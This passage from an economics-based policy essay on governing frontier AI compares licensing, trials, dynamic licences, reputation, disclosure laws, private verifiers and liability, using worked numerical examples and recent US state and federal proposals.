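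Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress article says a president could hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep the detailed tests classified but publish the level of computing power or capability at which review begins.

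### Who could set the standard, and on what measure

Leland's model requires somebody who can tell whether a product meets the minimum standard, L. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules uses the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds would determine which models need testing, but they can't serve as L, because a model trained with more computation is not necessarily less safe.

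OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity, like the weight of Barzel's oranges, is easy to measure but is a poor guide to quality.

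A measure closer to safety would be the time a skilled team needs to get dangerous help out of a model. A regulator might set the minimum, L, at 200 hours. But the result would depend on the team's skill, and a trick discovered a month later could reduce it to two hours. So the regulator would have to repeat the test after release and be able to withdraw its approval.

The regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI could test every frontier release in time. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government tests could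 be faster than those of a private testing industry built from scratch.

### A trial before approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a regulator who can require a trial of an AI system and then refuse to approve it. A developer chooses how far its system goes beyond existing ones. The further it goes, the more uncertain everyone is about the harm it may do. Users pay less for a system that may harm them, but not for one that may harm only other people.

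Suppose there are 99 households and one developer, and the system is worth $50 to each household after allowing for the risk to its user, so the developer can charge $50. Each sale also does some expected harm, h, to each of the 100 parties. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it sells as long as h is below $50. Society gains only if 100h is below $50, so h must be below $0.50. If h is between $0.50 and $50, the developer sells a system that does more harm than good.

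A trial with a few users reduces the uncertainty. When the risk is high enough, the developer in the model runs a trial voluntarily, because the harm would affect it too. When the risk is very low, a trial is unnecessary. The regulator makes a difference at intermediate levels of risk, where the developer would sell to everyone at once although society would be better off testing first.

Guerreiro and colleagues also find that the best policy may involve more innovation than an unregulated market would produce. A novel system is less dangerous to try if a regulator can test it and withdraw it when the results are bad.

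Developers may still build systems that are too risky, because the regulator can't credibly threaten to approve only systems with the socially best level of innovation. Once a developer has paid for a riskier system and the trial has gone well, refusing approval would waste a useful system. A regulator who could intervene before training, when the developer has not yet spent the money, would have less of this problem.

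The economic model relies heavily on the trial. In its basic version, a few users reveal as much as a million would, and the regulator can completely reverse the first release. In practice, a trial with 1,000 users is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million tasks, and nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. A trial can also cause harm, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did.

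### Licences that depend on results

A regulator could rely less on trials if developers had to keep earning their licences after release. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a 2026 paper, studies licences that respond to the outcomes people experience, with the aim of separating models that serve the public's welfare from those that harm it. The paper uses a statistical approach called testing by betting, in which an inspector bets against a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true.

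Suppose a developer claims that its system fails at most once in 1,000 tasks, but an inspector suspects a rate of one in 100 (these numbers don't come from the paper). She starts with an imaginary $1. Each failure multiplies her money by 10, and each success reduces it by about 0.9 percent. If two of the first 100 tasks fail, she has about $41. If the developer's claim is true, she has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the regulator could suspend the licence if she does. A system that really fails once in 100 tasks would typically be suspended within a few hundred tasks.

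The inspector can check her total after every task and doesn't need to fix the number of tasks in advance. But this works only if she learns about the failures. A licence based on patients' experience would miss overtreatment, just as complaints to a licensing board miss it. She might have no clear evidence of a rare disaster until it happens.

### Utah's graded licence

Licensing a use means permitting an AI system to do only one job. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), Utah has let the company Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly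 sample.

This is close to the graded licence that Arrow suggested for doctors, with supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. Arrow worried that inspectors would struggle to check whether practitioners stayed within their limits. Software can be built to offer only the permitted drugs, and it records every choice. The reviewing physician can also judge whether the patient needed the drug, which the patient usually can't. But the physician has to rely on the information the system collected.

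If physicians find no serious mistake among 500 patients, Utah can be 95 percent confident that such mistakes affect fewer than about one patient in 170. That may be good enough for acne creams, since patients can see their own skin and few mistakes are grave. For a drug whose misuse might kill one patient in 10,000, physicians would have to review about 30,000 prescriptions by the same method. The evidence would also be less reliable if the company replaced its AI model, because the old model treated the first 500 patients.

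### Regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive has asked for much stricter rules on frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
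- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each model, and the government could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger new model would have to wait before it could help to build later ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days.
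- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. He argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument about fixed costs holds if the rules apply to companies of all sizes. A $20 million annual compliance bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

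The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt the smaller company, which answers much of this objection. But they would also exempt some products that may do harm. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Raising the thresholds would protect more start-ups but leave more of these models untested.

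Thresholds don't remove every advantage for the leading companies. Unlike the strict standard in Leland's model, a limit on the pace of progress could benefit the leader even if no company had to leave the market, because rivals barred from improving faster than a set rate can't catch up. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

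Some of the evidence favours Amodei. Barbers usually exempted themselves from the requirements they asked for, but these rules would apply to Anthropic from the start. Stanton reports that the company already waits 14 days before a new model may do research on improving future ones. That is much shorter than the wait proposed for everyone, as one would expect if a company falls behind by waiting alone. The history of midwife licensing also shows that the motive may not settle the matter.

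### Disclosure laws and reputation

Reputation can discipline an AI developer only if its customers find out what it has done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

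A safety framework describes what a developer intends to do, but a customer who reads it still doesn't know whether the developer follows it or whether the measures work. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent testing, complains in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that laws relying on such frameworks leave developers "grading their own homework".

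Incident reports contain information about results, but developers have a reason to withhold them. Suppose news of an incident would cost a company $20 million in sales. If the company conceals the incident and is exposed, it loses the same $20 million and pays a $1 million fine. Concealment is profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 95 percent. If customers react to a cover-up by cutting their purchases twice as much, so that the company loses $40 million in sales, that threshold falls to about 49 percent. Whistleblower protection discourages concealment by making exposure more likely.

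Confidential reporting gives AI developers less reason to hide incidents, but it also keeps customers from learning which developers to avoid. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish only anonymised summaries.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, publicly graded seven developers by name in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and has since done very well commercially. Its success is poor evidence that buyers reward safety, because customers may have preferred its models for other reasons.

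Job applicants may respond to companies' responsible practices more than customers do. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says only that customers sometimes have a similar effect. His account is plausible because an engineer can judge a safety practice better than most customers can, though he has an interest in giving it.

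### The premium for avoiding rare disasters

Shapiro's formula shows which faults reputation can prevent. Suppose a careful AI service costs $2 more per user each month to run than a careless one, and the interest rate is 1 percent a month. The reputation premium must then be at least $0.02 divided by d, the monthly chance that customers discover the carelessness.

| What carelessness leads to | Monthly detection probability d | Premium per user per month |
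|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that users can check | 0.5 | $0.04 |
| Data leaks that occasionally become public | 0.02 | $1 |
| A disaster about once in 83 years | 0.001 | $20 |

Four cents a month is a small price for fewer wrong answers. But hardly anyone would pay an extra $20 a month to keep a developer honest about a disaster they will probably never experience, especially if most of the victims would be strangers.

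Reports of near misses could greatly reduce the premium, because near misses are more common than disasters. If customers learned about enough of them to raise d from 0.001 to 0.02, the premium would fall from $20 to $1. The reports would have to name the developer, and customers would have to recognise a harmless incident as a sign of danger.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. Current American proposals call such bodies independent verification organisations. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some existing testing firms attack a system to find where it breaks, while others ask doctors or insurance adjusters to judge how it would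 perform in their field.

Connecticut has gone furthest toward licensing AI verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, describes a pilot under a 2026 law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed.

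The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, giving them a reason to be lenient. Hadfield and Freedman defend the system in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, pointing out that verifiers, not developers, would design and run the tests. Verifiers would have to show that their methods were independent before getting a licence, and the government could revoke it if they lost that independence. Freedman runs Fathom, which has written model legislation for such a system.

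Their reply answers only part of the objection. A verifier can design a rigorous test and still lose the client to a competitor with an easier one. The power to disqualify auditors did not solve this problem in Gujarat. It works only if somebody repeats enough of the tests to find out who is cheating.

The small number of developers makes the problem worse. If a verifier has two equally large clients, it loses half its income when one leaves. Splitting the market among five verifiers also reduces what each would lose if caught being dishonest. In the earlier example based on Strausz's model, no fee is high enough to keep certifiers honest when there are four or more of them, though that threshold depends on the interest rate and other assumptions. The dynamic-licensing paper also warns that market pressure on private regulators could lead to a race to the bottom.

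Connecticut could keep its five verifiers but assign them to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. The AI Frontiers essay argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that approved a dangerous system would risk its own money. Fire insurers, which also had their own money at risk, supported Underwriters Laboratories.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditing a developer is different from testing its models. An auditor might confirm that a company had fully followed its safety framework even if the framework omitted the most dangerous failure. An annual audit may also miss models released and replaced between audits.

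The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is much weaker. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but there are no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A developer that expects a bad result can decide that a test isn't appropriate, and buyers can't tell whether it had a legitimate reason.

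### Whether the developer or the user should pay

Liability can protect people who never bought the system, because a victim doesn't need a contract to sue. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that liability also increases automatically with the risk and lets companies, which often know most about the precautions, choose which ones to take. The comments would let developers and users divide liability between themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no say in it.

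The division affects how carefully each side behaves. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model an expert who uses AI to decide whether to do something that may harm a client. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert can't see how much it has invested. The expert can also pay to check the system's answer.

Suppose a lawyer can settle a case or go to trial. A trial is worth $10,000 to her but has a one-in-five chance of doing $100,000 of harm to her client, so on average it does $10,000 more harm than good. She asks an AI system, whose recommendation is well founded 90 percent of the time and random otherwise. If it recommends a trial, there is about a 6.5 percent chance that the recommendation is random. A check that would reveal this is therefore worth about $650, or 6.5 percent of $10,000. If the lawyer is liable for the harm, she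 will check whenever checking costs less than that. If the developer is liable, only her conscience and reputation give her a reason to check.

Making the lawyer liable gives the developer less reason to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues find that users should be liable only when it is crucial that they check the answers. If the system in the example became 99 percent reliable, a check would be worth only about $63. A lawyer whose checks cost $200 would stop making them, whoever was liable. Making the developer liable would then be better, because it would give the developer a reason to improve accuracy further. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

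In the model, developer liability can also make experts use AI less. An expert who knows she will have little reason to check the answers may avoid the system because a bad outcome would still damage her reputation. Better human checking can also lead to a less accurate system, and a better system can discourage checking that would still have been worthwhile. Shifting liability to the developer only if the expert has checked would avoid some of these problems, but a court would need evidence that she had checked.

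### Damage a company cannot pay for

Liability gives a company no reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model this limit by capping a developer's payment at its revenue. Suppose a system earns $1 billion, which is also its entire value to users, and has a 1 percent chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society is better off without the system. A developer that had to pay in full would not release it, but one that can lose only its $1 billion in revenue expects to pay $10 million and releases it.

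The government could instead charge for the expected damage in advance. A charge of $5 billion would stop this release even though the developer could never pay for the disaster. But the government and the developer would have to agree on the risk. If the developer believed that the chance of disaster was one in 10,000, it would consider the charge 100 times too high. The ideal charge in the model also depends on the developer's beliefs, because a developer that fears the harm needs less discouragement. Developers would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their fears to pay less. Because of these difficulties, Guerreiro and colleagues turn to testing and approval.

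Sharing liability would make more money available. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal under which AI companies would bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. If five companies could each pay $100 billion, together they could cover a $500 billion disaster. The four that did not cause it would lose $400 billion between them, so they would have a strong reason to watch the fifth. They might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. Gehrig and Jost's club of firms works in a similar way, but a club of the largest AI companies might also use its inspections to keep newcomers out.

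An insurer that covers many companies can improve their behaviour even without shared liability. LawAI compares such an insurer to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and gains more from fire-resistant houses than any one owner does. But insurers have to be willing to sell cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of exclusions for AI and a lack of data on the frequency and size of losses. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. The backstop would make insurance easier to get, but it would also reduce companies' incentive to avoid disasters unless they paid for it according to their risk.

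### Which remedy suits which attribute

| Attribute | Licensing | Reputation | Independent testing | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday usefulness | Seldom worth the cost | Works well | Helps buyers compare | Rarely needed |
| Factual reliability | Suits risky uses, with expert review | Works where users can check answers | Works if the questions resemble real use | Works if a victim can trace the error |
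| Model identity and billing | Little help | Weak without audits | Works with unannounced checks | Works once somebody proves the substitution |
| Data handling | Can require inspections | Weak until a leak becomes public | Works if inspectors can see internal systems | Works if victims can trace the leak |
| Resistance to misuse | Can exclude the weakest systems | Weak, since some buyers want less of it | Finds known weaknesses, though public scores may guide attackers | Helps outsiders if they can identify the system |
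| Rare severe failure | Can block a release if tests reveal the danger | Requires too large a premium | Needs too many trials for the rarest failures | Limited by the company's assets |

The case for relying on reputation is strongest for products such as coding assistants. A programmer uses one every day, can run the code it writes and can switch to a competitor next month. A licence would add little to what she learns for herself.

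Independent testing is most useful when honest buyers want to know something that a laboratory can measure but they can't measure themselves. For example, a hospital may want to confirm which model a reseller is supplying. A tester can send questions like an ordinary customer's, so the reseller doesn't know which requests are tests and can't single them out for better service.

Liability works best when the victim can be identified and the company can afford to pay for the harm. For example, if a lawyer loses a case because an AI system invented a precedent, the false citation is on record and the client's loss is small compared with a large developer's assets.

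The case for licensing a model is strongest when its release could injure many third parties, the damage could exceed the developer's assets, and nobody could reverse the release. A downloadable model that gives effective help with making biological weapons would meet all three conditions. Its buyers may not care about the danger or may even be looking for it, and compensation afterwards would be inadequate. The regulator would need a test that detects the danger before release. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, because people could otherwise download an equally dangerous model from abroad.
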